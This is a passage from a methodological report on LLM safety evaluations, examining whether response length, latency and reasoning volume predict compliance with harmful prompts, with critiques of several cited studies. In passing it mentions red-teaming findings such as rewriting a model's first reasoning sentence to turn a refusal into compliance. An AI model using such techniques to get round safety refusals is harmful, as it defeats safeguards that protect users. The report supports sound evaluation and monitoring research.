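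Clustering corrects the uncertainty but doesn't change the estimate. In the opening example, it would only widen the interval around the misleading 0.90. It also needs a reasonable number of clusters. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that intervals from clustered standard errors can fail in small evaluations. Accounting for uncertainty about new models would require resampling models as well as clustering by prompt.

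### A baseline that knows only the prompt and model

When most cells have only one attempt, the best remaining test is whether adding length improves predictions of compliance. The analyst trains one classifier on the prompt's features and the model's identity, trains another on the same information plus length, and compares their predictions on prompts not used to train either one. In the opening example, the model's identity alone gives an AUROC of 0.90, and adding length does not change it.

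Bulut used this design to test early reasoning signals. The baseline included the model's identity, the problem's topic and difficulty, and simple features of its text. It scored 0.83 on new problems, and adding the early signals raised the score to 0.85. The 95% interval for the change was −0.054 to +0.167, which shows no clear gain but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

If the baseline misses something about the prompt that affects both length and compliance, the comparison will wrongly attribute its effect to length. When a log contains many models' responses to the same prompts, the analyst can strengthen the baseline by including how often the other models complied with each prompt.

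Scoring each attempt by the compliance rate of the other attempts in its cell biases comparisons within the cell. Suppose a model complied four times out of ten. For each compliance, three of the other nine attempts are compliances, and for each refusal, four of the nine are. The score therefore ranks every refusal above every compliance, and its within-cell AUROC is 0 instead of 0.5, as Bulut points out. An analyst who compared length with this score within cells would make length look far better than it is. Calculating the baseline from a separate set of attempts avoids the problem.

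## Latency and the provider that serves the model

Latency needs more care than length because it depends on the service as well as the text. Two providers can run the same model on the same prompt and return equally long answers in very different amounts of time.

### The parts of a response time

The time from sending a request to receiving the last token is roughly

$$T = W + P + (R + A)\,\tau,$$

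where $W$ is the time spent on the network and in the provider's queue, $P$ is the time the model takes to process the prompt, $R$ and $A$ are the numbers of reasoning and answer tokens, and $\tau$ is the average time per token.

The invented record near the start of this report had 640 reasoning tokens and 910 answer tokens, which the model generated in 29.8 of the request's 31.4 seconds, or about 52 tokens per second. The reasoning took about 12 seconds, the answer about 17.5 and everything else 1.6. If the provider hadn't reported the reasoning tokens, the same record would show 910 tokens in 29.8 seconds, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that the service was slow.

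| Part | Effect of the response | Effect of the service |
|---|---|---|
| Network and queue ($W$) | None | Distance, load, rate limits |
| Prompt processing ($P$) | None | Hardware, load, caching |
| Number of tokens ($R + A$) | Large | Token cap, limits on reasoning |
| Time per token ($\tau$) | Small | Hardware, batching, load, quantization |

*Caching* means a provider keeps its processed version of a prompt and reuses it, so if a team sends one prompt ten times, the first attempt may take longer than the other nine. *Batching* means processing several customers' requests together, which raises total output but can slow each request. *Quantization* means storing a model's weights less precisely, which usually makes the model cheaper and faster to run.

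The time to process a prompt also depends on the model's design. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that this time grew almost in proportion to prompt length for Claude Sonnet but followed a clearly different curve for the GPT models it tested.

Two common measurements separate the parts. Li and colleagues define *time to first token* as the wait between sending the request and receiving the first output token, which covers $W$ and $P$. They calculate *tokens per second* from the generation time after the first token. For reasoning models, *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) also measures the time to the first visible token, which can arrive tens of seconds after the first reasoning token. None of these times can be recovered from a log that stores only the total duration.

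### The Failure-First latency figures

Failure-First's *Corpus Pattern Mining* reports that compliant responses took 49.6 seconds on average and refusals took 25.3 seconds. These averages come from 3,972 records with a duration, spread across four labels. The last column below gives average answer lengths from a different set of records, the 958 with reasoning tokens.

| Label | Records with a duration | Average duration | Average answer length |
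|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal wording with harmful content | 121 | 51.4 s | 2,257 tokens |
| Compliance | 2,025 | 49.6 s | 2,029 tokens |
| Partial compliance | 342 | 41.2 s | 1,588 tokens |
| Refusal | 1,484 | 25.3 s | 1,227 tokens |

Failure-First suggests that responses with both refusal wording and harmful content take longest because they involve the most internal processing. But the labels rank in the same order by answer length as by latency, so these responses may take longest because they are the longest to write out.

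The project calls the finding preliminary. It warns that the durations include network delays, which vary by provider and time of day, and that longer responses may explain the difference. It still proposes latency as a "model-agnostic" safety signal, with extra checks for any response that takes much longer than the model's typical refusal. That rule would need a separate baseline for each model, and probably for each provider.

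### How many seconds the extra tokens explain

An earlier article by Failure-First gives both durations and token counts, which allows a rough estimate of how much of the difference in duration comes from token count. Compliances averaged 42.2 seconds and 1,313 tokens, and refusals averaged 22.4 seconds and 850 tokens. The refusals therefore arrived at about 38 tokens per second. At that speed, the 463 extra tokens in a compliance would take about 12 seconds, which leaves roughly 7.5 seconds of the 20-second difference unexplained.

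Unlogged reasoning could account for the remaining 7.5 seconds, which is enough time to generate about 285 tokens at 38 tokens per second. The same article reports that reasoning models generated 551 more reasoning tokens before complying than before refusing, but the project did not find this difference in a later analysis. The extra reasoning would explain the remaining time if the 551-token figure were right, about half of the records came from reasoning models, and the token counts left out their reasoning.

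Slower models or providers could also explain the rest of the latency difference. The compliances arrived at 31 tokens per second, perhaps because more of them came from slower ones. At this speed, the 463 extra tokens would take about 15 seconds instead of 12, so the share of the difference explained by length depends on which speed the analyst uses.

The calculation also treats the whole duration as generation time. If every call included a fixed wait of five seconds, the refusals' true generation speed would be about 49 tokens per second, and the extra tokens would account for only 9.5 seconds.

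These numbers illustrate the method, but we can't tell from them how much of the latency difference is due to length. The token averages come from 2,628 results, and Failure-First doesn't report how many results had durations, so the two sets of averages may cover different records. Measuring length's share of the difference requires records with both a token count and a duration, analyzed separately for each model and provider.

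### The same model on different services

Gao and colleagues timed 78 *endpoints*, each a particular version of a model on a particular provider. Nineteen served the same open-weight model, gpt-oss-120B. The main speed test used prompts of about 10,000 tokens, sent one at a time from the eastern United States.

| Measurement for gpt-oss-120B | Lowest endpoint | Highest endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Output speed | 248 tokens/s | 2,988 tokens/s |
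| Median time to first token | 0.18 s | 0.36 s |
| Time to first token, slowest 1% of calls | 0.42 s | 1.20 s |
| Accuracy on competition mathematics | 41.5% | 51.0% |

A 1,000-token answer would take about four seconds to generate on the slowest endpoint and a third of a second on the fastest. In *VerbosityGuard*, compliances from gpt-oss-120B average 5.17 times as many tokens as refusals. Since the endpoints' speeds differ by a factor of 12, a typical compliance from the fastest endpoint would still arrive before a typical refusal from the slowest. Pooling data from different endpoints can therefore create, hide or reverse a latency difference between compliances and refusals.

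The six endpoints that ran a more heavily quantized version also scored on average nine percentage points lower on competition mathematics than the 13 that ran a more precise one. Gao and colleagues don't report refusal rates, so it is unclear whether quantization affected compliance. If it did, it would be a confounder, because it also affects speed. But speed alone can't show which version an endpoint runs, since the fastest endpoint ran the more precise version on specialised chips.

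Li and colleagues studied real traffic from October to December 2025, using request logs and timing measurements from AI Ping, a service that routes requests among providers. Some providers handled over a million calls and were slow on fewer than 0.3% of them, while others with less traffic were slow on about 5%. Across about a million requests to DeepSeek-V3.2, choosing among providers gave an average output speed about 90% higher than using the official service.

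The data are observational and customers choose providers to suit their tasks, so Li and colleagues avoid saying that a provider causes its latency. They don't publish the cutoff for a slow response, and several of them work for the company whose routing they evaluated. The wide variation between services is still consistent with what Gao and colleagues found using identical test requests.

Latency also varies with the time of day and with how long a provider has listed the model. Request volume in the AI Ping data was lowest between 6 and 8 a.m. and highest between 3 and 4 p.m., Beijing time. For several models, the time to first token was shorter at the end of the study than in the first week after a provider listed them. A team that tests a compliant model in the afternoon and a cautious one overnight could therefore find a latency difference that comes partly from load.

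### Endpoints that serve another model

Comparing responses within a cell assumes that one model produced all of them, but some providers run a different model from the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looked for this among *shadow APIs*, unofficial resellers that don't document where they send requests. The study found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and tested three of them on eight models each.

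Eleven of the resulting 24 endpoints failed a fingerprint test, which compares an endpoint's answers to chosen questions with those of known models. In a trial on endpoints with known models, the test wrongly flagged 3% of those serving the advertised model, so false alarms are unlikely to explain 11 failures. Two resellers answered requests for DeepSeek-Reasoner with what appeared to be DeepSeek-Chat, which doesn't reason before answering. A log of those calls would contain quick answers under the name of a reasoning model.

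On one set of harmful requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash also received different harmfulness scores: 0.90 through Google's official service and about 0.67 through all three resellers. The resellers' endpoints had passed the fingerprint test, but they scored only about 37% on medical questions, compared with 84% for the official service. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the right model with little or no reasoning. Less reasoning would change latency and compliance together, although the harmfulness score may also have fallen because the answers were less competent.

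Latency was also less predictable on the resellers, with a standard deviation more than twice the official service's in 17 of 48 comparisons. The study excluded official distributors and services such as OpenRouter that disclose their routing, so its results can't be extended to established providers.

A provider can also substitute a cheaper model on only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), which describes a test for this, points out that honest providers also change their outputs through undocumented settings and default instructions. Partial substitution makes log analysis particularly hard because one cell can contain responses from two models.

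### Endpoints that change over time

Even official endpoints change. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent the same request repeatedly to six OpenAI model names over two months and collected 69,600 responses. OpenAI returned each response with a code identifying the configuration that produced it. Each model name, including dated versions that users often assume are fixed, produced between 37 and 223 different codes, and no code accounted for more than 18.8% of a name's responses.

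A new code may reflect a change of hardware or software that doesn't alter the model's behaviour. To look for changes in the output itself, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent a one-letter prompt to 189 endpoints every hour and recorded the probabilities of the likeliest first tokens. They flagged 37 probable changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, but none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. One of those 19 served a dated version of GPT-4o, from which Ristea and Mavroudis later recorded 129 different codes. The two studies covered different periods, but together they suggest that many changes of code have little effect on the output.

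Chauvin and colleagues' rate works out to 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, so about one endpoint in ten would change during a six-week test campaign. The true rate may be higher because they flagged only large shifts.

The models a provider serves can change substantially within a year. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested how models made investment decisions about startups whose founders differed in gender, origin and university. Of four models tested in September 2025, only one was still available through the same route under the same name a year later. Its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes. The study measured bias rather than compliance, but it shows why an analyst shouldn't treat records from different dates as equivalent just because the model name is the same.

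A difference between endpoints is hard to interpret afterwards. For Llama 70B, the length ratio was 1.08 on the free endpoint and 3.27 on the paid one, but Failure-First made no controlled comparison of the two. Free and paid endpoints may share the same underlying service, since Chauvin and colleagues found the same change on both endpoints for two models. Sending the same prompts to both Llama endpoints, with the same settings and at about the same time, would show whether the difference remains.

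### Testing what latency adds to token counts

To test whether latency adds anything to the token counts, an analyst can predict each response's latency from those counts and the service, then check whether compliances take longer than predicted. One suitable regression is

$$\log T_i = \alpha_{e_i} + \eta_{h_i} + f_{e_i}(N_i, R_i, A_i) + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $e_i$ is the endpoint (the combination of model and provider), $h_i$ is the hour, and $N_i$, $R_i$ and $A_i$ are the prompt, reasoning and answer tokens. The baseline $\alpha$ and the curve $f$ can differ between endpoints. The residual $\varepsilon_i$ is positive if the response took longer than predicted.

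The analyst then calculates $\theta_{\text{cell}}$, the within-cell AUROC, with the residual as the correlate. A value near 0.5 means that latency adds little information beyond the token counts, at least on average.

Taking the logarithm of latency keeps a few very slow calls from dominating the result, but it makes the shape of the fitted curve important. Suppose every call has a fixed wait of two seconds and then takes 20 milliseconds per token. A 50-token refusal takes three seconds and a 1,000-token compliance takes 22. Dividing by the token count gives 60 milliseconds per token for the refusal and 22 for the compliance, so the refusal looks almost three times as slow even though both calls had the same fixed wait and generation speed. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of latency and token count can leave a smaller version of this error. Plotting the residuals against the token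 count will show whether the curve fits.

The regression can also hide a real signal. Compliant answers usually have more tokens than refusals, so it may attribute some of the delay caused by complying to the token count. To avoid this, the analyst can fit the regression on harmless prompts sent to the same endpoints during the same period, then apply it to the harmful ones. The harmless prompts must produce both very short and very long answers.

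The hour is only a rough measure of load. Sending a short, fixed request to each endpoint every few minutes would give a better one, and Gao and colleagues use such probes to measure performance. Without a good measure of load, the residuals will be noisier. If their standard deviation is 0.3 on the log scale, the usual 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference in latency requires about 155 compliances and 155 refusals. An unstable service can double the standard deviation, which quadruples both numbers.

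### What a remaining difference could mean

If compliances still take longer than predicted, several causes are possible. Many of them leave different traces in the log:

| Possible cause | Pattern in the timings | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden filter reads the answer before release | The delay grows with the length of the answer | Harmless answers of the same length |
| The model reasons without reporting it | A long wait, then normal speed | Billed tokens and time to first visible token |
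| The testing script retries failed calls | Some calls last longer by a similar amount | Number of retries and time without waiting |
| The provider switches between models | Two groups of speeds in one cell | Returned model name and configuration code |

Retries can be related to compliance if the script retries any call that exceeds a fixed time limit, because long answers exceed the limit more often and most long answers may be compliant. The total time may include every attempt, while the token count covers only the final one.

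If a provider switches between models, latency can correlate strongly with compliance, in either direction. Suppose a provider sends 80 of 100 identical requests to the advertised model, which complies with 10% of them, and 20 to a faster model, which complies with half. Fast responses are then five times as likely to be compliant as slow ones. Under the log's definition of a cell, latency would satisfy the cell claim, but only because it reveals which model answered.

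A safety filter can also make refusals slower. *Issue: Gemini 3.1 Pro charges tokens for safety-rejected requests*, a user's post on Google's developer forum, reports that Gemini 3 Pro blocked unsafe prompts immediately without using any tokens, while Gemini 3.1 Pro receives a hidden safety instruction, reasons about the request and writes a refusal. Google hasn't confirmed this. If the report is true, refusals would be much slower on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a latency threshold set on Gemini 3 Pro could fail there.

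The Failure-First corpus is poorly suited to the full test because its provider field often doesn't identify the service. Its Ollama records are a better place to start, because local runs avoid public networks and other customers' queues, and the tester can check which version of the model ran. These records could be enough for a first test if those with token counts also have durations and enough of them share a model and prompt.

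## Reasoning volume before the answer

A model that reasons before it answers takes longer to respond, so any relation between reasoning and compliance would affect latency too. Failure-First has measured that relation three times, with three different results:

| Analysis | Mean reasoning tokens before compliances | Mean before refusals | Difference | Compliances and refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
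| Article on reasoning models | 1,288 | 737 | 75% more | Not given |
| *Corpus Pattern Mining* | 951 | 744 | 28% more | 444 and 347 |
| Length report | 1,129 | 1,110 | 2% more | 72 and 65 |

In the length report, reasoning volume has an AUROC of 0.503, which is about chance level. Failure-First withdraws the 75% claim in the same report and suggests that the earlier analysis used a different subset or different grading criteria.

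### What changed between the three analyses

*Corpus Pattern Mining* and the length report describe a corpus of the same size, but the subset with reasoning tokens shrinks from 791 compliances and refusals in the first to 137 in the second. The 137 come from about five models and three providers, and the length report doesn't explain why it leaves out the others.

The mix of models also appears to have changed. Between the first analysis and the second, the refusal average hardly moved, while the compliance average fell by a quarter. Between the second and the third, the refusal average rose by half and the compliance average by less than a fifth. Adding a model that reasons at length and refuses most requests would produce this later change without any individual model behaving differently, because it would raise the refusal average and barely affect the compliance average.

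Labels may have changed too, because the model judge that replaced the keyword rule can label the same response differently. If the keyword rule had mistaken some refusals with long reasoning for compliance, relabeling them would lower the average reasoning volume for compliant responses. That average did fall between the first analysis and the second.

How in-between labels are counted matters less. *Corpus Pattern Mining* has 61 responses that combine refusal wording with harmful content, and they average 1,007 reasoning tokens. Counting them as refusals reduces the 28% difference to 21%, and counting them as compliances raises it to 29%. Failure-First's *Annual Report 2026* (2026) finds no significant difference in reasoning tokens between these responses and plain compliances (p = 0.21), although a real difference could easily go undetected in a group this small.

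The average reasoning length of compliant responses also depends on the kind of compliance. In another analysis of reasoning traces, Failure-First found an average of 1,131 reasoning tokens when a model stated a safety concern and then complied at least partly, but 848 when it complied without stating one. A subset with a larger share of compliant responses that state a concern will therefore have a higher average.

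The null result in the length report doesn't refute the first analysis, mainly because it comes from a different set of models. It is also imprecise. The effect size in the first article implies a standard deviation of about 1,470 tokens. If the spread was similar among the 137 records, the difference of 19 tokens has a 95% margin of error of about ±490. That range includes the 207-token difference in *Corpus Pattern Mining* and only just excludes the original 551. A sample of this size would detect an effect as large as the original only about 59% of the time.

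*Corpus Pattern Mining* proposes another signal, the share of a model's output that is reasoning. This share averages 41.7% for refusals and 34.7% for compliances. But compliant answers are longer, averaging 2,029 tokens compared with 1,227 for refusals, so the share would differ even if reasoning volume did not. If both had 744 reasoning tokens before the answer, the share would be 38% for a refusal of average length and 27% for a compliance of average length. In the length report's 137 records, answer length alone has an AUROC of 0.636, and adding the reasoning tokens to it leaves the AUROC at 0.636.

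### One reasoning model against three others

The article on reasoning models also argues that models designed to reason can be much less safe under some conditions. As evidence, it reports that DeepSeek R1 complied with 56.0% of 159 adversarial prompts, while three models that Failure-First classes as non-reasoning complied far less often: 2.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, 4.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 10.2% for GPT-5.2.

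The p-value for this gap is about 6 × 10⁻³⁹, so chance can't explain it. But R1 also has a different developer and different safety training from the other three models, and either could explain the gap just as well as reasoning. More prompts would not separate these explanations, because only one of the four models is a reasoning model. Failure-First acknowledges this limitation, and also that the four models received overlapping but not identical prompts.

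Comparing each reasoning model with a closely related model is fairer. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026) did this for five model families, using 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless but sensitive ones in each run. It scored each model by its refusal rate on the harmful prompts minus its refusal rate on the harmless ones. The reasoning version scored clearly lower in two families and about the same in two.

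DeepSeek's R1 was the only reasoning model here that clearly outperformed its non-reasoning relative, even though Failure-First's evidence against reasoning came from R1. In one comparison, R1 refused 85% of harmful prompts and 8% of harmless ones, while its relative, DeepSeek V3, refused 78% and 23%. Some pairs also differ in size or training, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of reasoning.

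### Three explanations for the same correlation

Suppose a log does show more reasoning before compliances than before refusals. There are at least three possible explanations:

- **Reasoning changes the decision.** The model starts undecided, and further reasoning makes it more likely to comply.
- **An early leaning fixes both.** The opening of the trace, which the causal graph includes but the log doesn't record, determines both how long the model reasons and whether it complies.
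- **The prompt causes both.** Harder or more ambiguous requests lead to more reasoning, and the model also complies with them more often.

The third explanation does not require reasoning volume and compliance to be related within any prompt. Suppose a model receives a clear prompt and an ambiguous prompt 100 times each. It always reasons for 400 tokens about the clear prompt and complies 10 times. It always reasons for 1,000 tokens about the ambiguous prompt and complies 50 times. Compliant responses then average 47% more reasoning tokens than refusals (900 versus 614), even though reasoning volume does not predict which attempts at either prompt will be compliant.

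The three explanations make different predictions for attempts in the same cell:

| Explanation | Does volume separate compliances from refusals? | Do new answers from the same opening agree? | Does changing the volume after the opening change the compliance rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning changes the decision | Usually | Often not | Yes |
| An early leaning fixes both | Yes | Mostly | No |
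| The prompt causes both | No | No more than answers from different openings | No |

The first answer is only "usually" because a model could change its decision without writing more than it otherwise would. The explanations can also be true at the same time. For example, the prompt may determine the outcome in most cases and reasoning may determine it in the rest.

### How early the outcome is settled

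Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested how much reasoning contributes to refusal in four open models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They used 2,500 harmful prompts from two difficult test sets and 2,885 harmless prompts, most of which resemble harmful requests. Four safety classifiers labelled the final answers.

They first trained a probe on the model's activations at the first reasoning token to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. For this experiment, they enlarged the harmless set to 6,750 prompts and generated one answer per prompt. The probe's AUROC was 0.84 to 0.95, depending on the model and prompt set. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on refusals and on compliances, was 76% to 88%. A classifier given only the text of the first token did little better than chance.

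Next, they sampled eight reasoning traces for each prompt and cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. The model then gave eight final answers from each cut trace. If a share $q$ of those answers are refusals, the disagreement between them is $4q(1-q)$, which is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly. The average disagreement was already below 0.2 at the 20% cut and fell further at later cuts. Answers decided by a fair coin would average 0.875.

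For each prompt, a third experiment compared 32 answers given with reasoning switched off to 32 given after reasoning. The majority label stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and prompt set. When it changed, three of the models tended to comply more after reasoning, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more. No model improved consistently on both harmful and harmless prompts.

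Finally, Ri and colleagues looked for places where a trace switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. Only 15% to 34% of traces contained a switch. They measured each switch's effect by sampling 100 final answers from the trace before the switch and 100 from after it. Between 71% and 92% of switches made no significant difference. The others nearly always moved the answers in the same direction as the text, so reasoning sometimes changes the decision.

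### How far this supports an early leaning

The probe result is weaker support than it appears, because the probe mostly detects information in the prompt. When Ri and colleagues trained probes at earlier positions, the signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near its end, before the model had generated anything. At the end of the prompt, all attempts at the same prompt have essentially the same activations and get the same score, so the within-cell AUROC is 0.5. At the first reasoning token, attempts can differ only because of that token, and its text carried almost no information.

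The experiment also has only one answer per prompt, so it has no same-cell pairs to compare. Its AUROC therefore shows that the model is more likely to refuse some prompts than others, which fits the third explanation as well as the second. Bulut's mathematics probe, described earlier, also had a high pooled AUROC but no signal within problems. However, a score based on the prompt could not reach 0.95 if most outcomes had close to even odds, so the prompt must determine a large share of the outcomes.

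*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) also suggests that later reasoning adds little. Across seven models, the AUROC of probes that predicted harmful output stopped rising after about 1,000 reasoning tokens. This result is again an average over different prompts.

The cut traces come closer to a test within a prompt, but if a model refuses a prompt every time, its answers will agree after any opening. If the early-leaning explanation is right, some prompts should produce both openings that nearly always lead to refusal and openings that nearly always lead to compliance. With eight traces per prompt, the experiment has the data to check this, but the published measure only averages the disagreement within each trace. An earlier section described how changing the first sentence of reasoning can be enough to turn a refusal into compliance, so such prompts do exist, but it is less clear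 how common they are.

Agreement at the 20% cut also doesn't guarantee that the final answer will be the same. If all eight answers were compliant at 20% and all eight were refusals at 100%, the disagreement would be zero at both points. An average disagreement of 0.2 could mean that every cut trace has about a 6% chance of the less common outcome, or that nearly a quarter of them are equally likely to end in compliance or refusal and the rest are settled.

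The effect on reasoning volume is the least tested part of the explanation. Ri and colleagues measured how the opening relates to the answer, but none of these experiments tested whether the opening also determines how long the model reasons. The study is good evidence that later reasoning seldom changes the outcome in these models, but it doesn't explain why a log would contain longer traces before compliances.

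### When more reasoning makes answers safer

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, found a much larger effect of reasoning. Their models had to combine scattered pieces of a long document before the harmful aim of a request became clear. The table gives the results for GPT-OSS-20B at a context length of 16,000 tokens:

| Effort setting | Average reasoning | Safe answers | Complied without recognising the harm |
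|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 characters | 7% | 72.7% |
| Medium | 1,949 characters | 60% | 21.7% |
| High | 3,884 characters | 76% | 13.0% |

For the larger GPT-OSS-120B, the safe rate rose from 12% to 40%, then to 63% at 64,000 tokens. Without any surrounding text, it rose from 72% to 91%, then to 92%.

Fu and colleagues count an answer as safe unless a judge gives it the highest of five harmfulness scores, so an incomplete answer can count as safe, and these rates aren't quite refusal rates. The fall in unrecognised harm may explain the improvement, but they point out that analysing traces can't establish that recognition caused it.

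The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Fu and colleagues varied effort only in GPT-OSS models, and GPT-OSS-20B was also the exception in the experiments by Ri and colleagues, where more reasoning made it refuse more. The prompts also differ. A model can recognise harm while reading a request that states its aim openly, but it may need reasoning to put together an aim scattered through a document, and 311 characters is only about fifty words.

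Results for openly harmful requests support this. In a study of refusal wording, Li, Wang and colleagues used 200 such requests and found that turning reasoning on changed refusal rates by at most 1.5 percentage points in four models. It did change the wording of some refusals. For Qwen3-32B, the share of refusals that gave no reason fell from 18.3% to 8.9%, which probably made its refusals longer.

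Other models comply less when they reason less. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) limited how many tokens DeepSeek-R1 models of three sizes could use for reasoning. On one set of harmful prompts, compliance fell as the limit fell from 1,024 tokens to fewer than ten, and it was lowest with reasoning off. On a more adversarial set, compliance stayed high at limits down to 32 tokens, then dropped sharply.

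More reasoning can raise compliance in one model and lower it in another. If a log combines data from both models, the two effects can cancel out. The null result in Failure-First's length report, which covered about five models, could hide such effects.

### Four ways to change the amount of reasoning

Experiments on reasoning volume use several different interventions, and most of them change something else as well:

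| Intervention | What else changes |
|---|---|
| Switch reasoning off | The prompt template, and sometimes the temperature |
| Choose a lower effort or budget | Often the system prompt, and how the model reasons from the start |
| Cut the trace after a fixed number of tokens | The model answers from an unfinished line of thought |
| Ask the model to be brief | The prompt itself |

**Switching reasoning off** may not remove it. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) found that in models with both modes, the "off" mode works more like milder reasoning than a separate way of answering. In *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?*, five of seven reasoning models still reasoned in an experiment meant to suppress their reasoning. Switching reasoning off can also involve changing other settings. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, *HireWatch* (2026), a study of compliance with employment law, had to compare answers without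 reasoning at a temperature of 0 with answers after reasoning at a temperature of 1, so any difference could come from the reasoning or the temperature.

**Choosing an effort or budget** sends a request that the provider or model may not follow. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, made 12,350 calls through OpenRouter in a study of cognitive biases, and recorded how many reasoning tokens each model used:

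| Requested setting | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (thinking version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| Limit of 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| Limit of 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| Limit of 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Claude stayed within its token limits but used only a small part of the larger ones. OpenRouter converts a token limit for OpenAI's models into an effort level, and all three limits seem to have produced the same level for GPT-5.1. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoned even when Kraishan asked them not to, and exceeded the 1,024-token limit in 79% and 52% of calls, respectively. Recording only the requested limits would have made GPT-5.1's three nearly identical conditions look like three different amounts of reasoning.

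How much the effort setting changes the length of reasoning also depends on the task. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that it made little difference for arithmetic, and that reasoning length varied far more between tasks than between effort levels. But Fu and colleagues found a twelvefold increase from low to high effort, and in *HireWatch* the reasoning text of Sonnet 4.6 roughly tripled.

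Kraishan measures reasoning by the tokens actually consumed, which avoids assuming that the model used the amount requested. However, this loses part of the benefit of an experiment, because the experimenter sets only the limit. How much of it the model uses can depend on the prompt and on an early leaning toward an answer. A safer analysis compares outcomes by the assigned limit and uses the token counts to check that the limit changed how much the model reasoned.

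**Cutting the trace** controls the number of tokens more directly. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how reasoning models interpret "some" and "or", points out that a cap on trace length leaves the model and template unchanged, while the reasoning switch and GPT-OSS effort levels do not. But cutting off a long trace does not make it equivalent to a short one that the model finished.

Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, compared finished short reasoning with interrupted long reasoning on science and general knowledge questions. They let GPT-OSS models finish reasoning at low or medium effort, then stopped high-effort traces at the same length. Answers from the finished traces were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate. In a safety test, an interruption might come after the model has worked out what the user wants but before it has considered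 the harm. If the model then complied, the interruption would be the cause, and the model might have refused if it had planned a short trace.

Asking a model to be brief gives only loose control over the length of its reasoning. When Carlon and colleagues told Qwen3-14B it had a token limit, its reasoning became 12% to 17% shorter, but the size of the limit made little difference. On the science questions, median reasoning length rose only from 3,741 to 3,925 tokens when the stated limit rose from 512 to 16,384. A separate instruction to reason concisely and give an early answer worked better, reducing the median on the general knowledge questions from 1,083 to 679 tokens. In a safety test, such an instruction might also change how the model interprets the request.

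An analyst can avoid all four interventions by sampling several natural traces for each prompt and comparing the short ones with the long ones. *Entertain, then Cancel* does this with eight traces per item. The comparison holds the prompt, model and settings fixed, so it suits an existing log, but the early leaning can still differ between short and long traces. It therefore tests the cell claim but does not show that reasoning volume affects the answer.

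### What a log of reasoning tokens can establish

If reasoning volume separates compliances from refusals within cells, the prompt can't be the whole explanation. Failure-First could test this on the 791 compliances and refusals in *Corpus Pattern Mining* by linking each one to its prompt and counting the cells that contain both. The analysis should report each model separately, because opposite effects would cancel out in an average. It should also put different effort settings in separate cells.

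A within-cell difference could arise because longer reasoning leads to compliance, or because an early leaning affects both the length of the trace and the outcome. Stored traces could help distinguish these explanations. A judge could read only the first few sentences of each trace and label them as leaning towards compliance, towards refusal or neither. If longer traces still ended in compliance more often among attempts with the same label, a simple early leaning would be a less likely explanation. This would not establish a causal effect, because three labels can't capture everything about an opening. The same limitation affects any estimate of how much of an effect passes through reasoning.

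The token counts also need checking. *Corpus Pattern Mining* includes only records with more than zero reasoning tokens, which drops attempts where the model answered without reasoning. If those attempts were mostly quick refusals, leaving them out raises the refusal average and makes the difference look smaller. An analyst who includes them has to separate true zeros from missing values. According to *HireWatch*, Anthropic's usage records don't include reasoning token counts, so that study used character counts instead. Character counts can rank attempts by the same model, but pooling them with token counts from other models would create false differences.

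Even an accurate count of reasoning length doesn't show what the model wrote. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* sorted 2,844 traces by content. When the model weighed reasons for and against helping, it made the right decision on 81% of both harmful and harmless prompts. When it treated the decision as straightforward, it was right on 61% of harmful prompts and 97% of harmless ones. A smaller model trained to imitate R1's reasoning wrote longer traces than R1, averaging 4,729 characters against 3,533, but refused 65% of harmful prompts, compared with R1's 85%.

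## Mediation analysis of length and reasoning

After a developer updates a model, its responses get longer, and the share that a judge labels harmful rises from 16% to 39%. If the extra length accounts for most of the rise, restoring the old length might undo much of it. If it accounts for little, the developer has to look at what else the update changed.

*Mediation analysis* divides the effect of a change into a part that passes through a mediator, such as length or the amount of reasoning, and a part that doesn't. It therefore applies only when there is a change to study, such as a new model, further training or a different system prompt. An analyst who only wants to know whether length separates compliances from refusals has no such change and should compare responses within cells instead.

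### What length can and can't mediate

A mediator has to come before the outcome it affects. If the opening words of a response settle whether the model helps or refuses, the response's final length can't affect that outcome unless the token cap cuts the response off before the harmful part.

Length can still matter after the model has decided whether to comply, though. A longer response has room for more harmful detail, so shorter responses would be safer. But a judge may also be more likely to mislabel a long refusal as compliance. If that explains the effect, shorter responses would only look safer, and the developer should fix the judge. Repeating the analysis with careful human labels can help distinguish these explanations, because the effect through length should shrink if it came from the judge's errors.

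Reasoning comes before the answer, so its volume can mediate an effect on compliance itself.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

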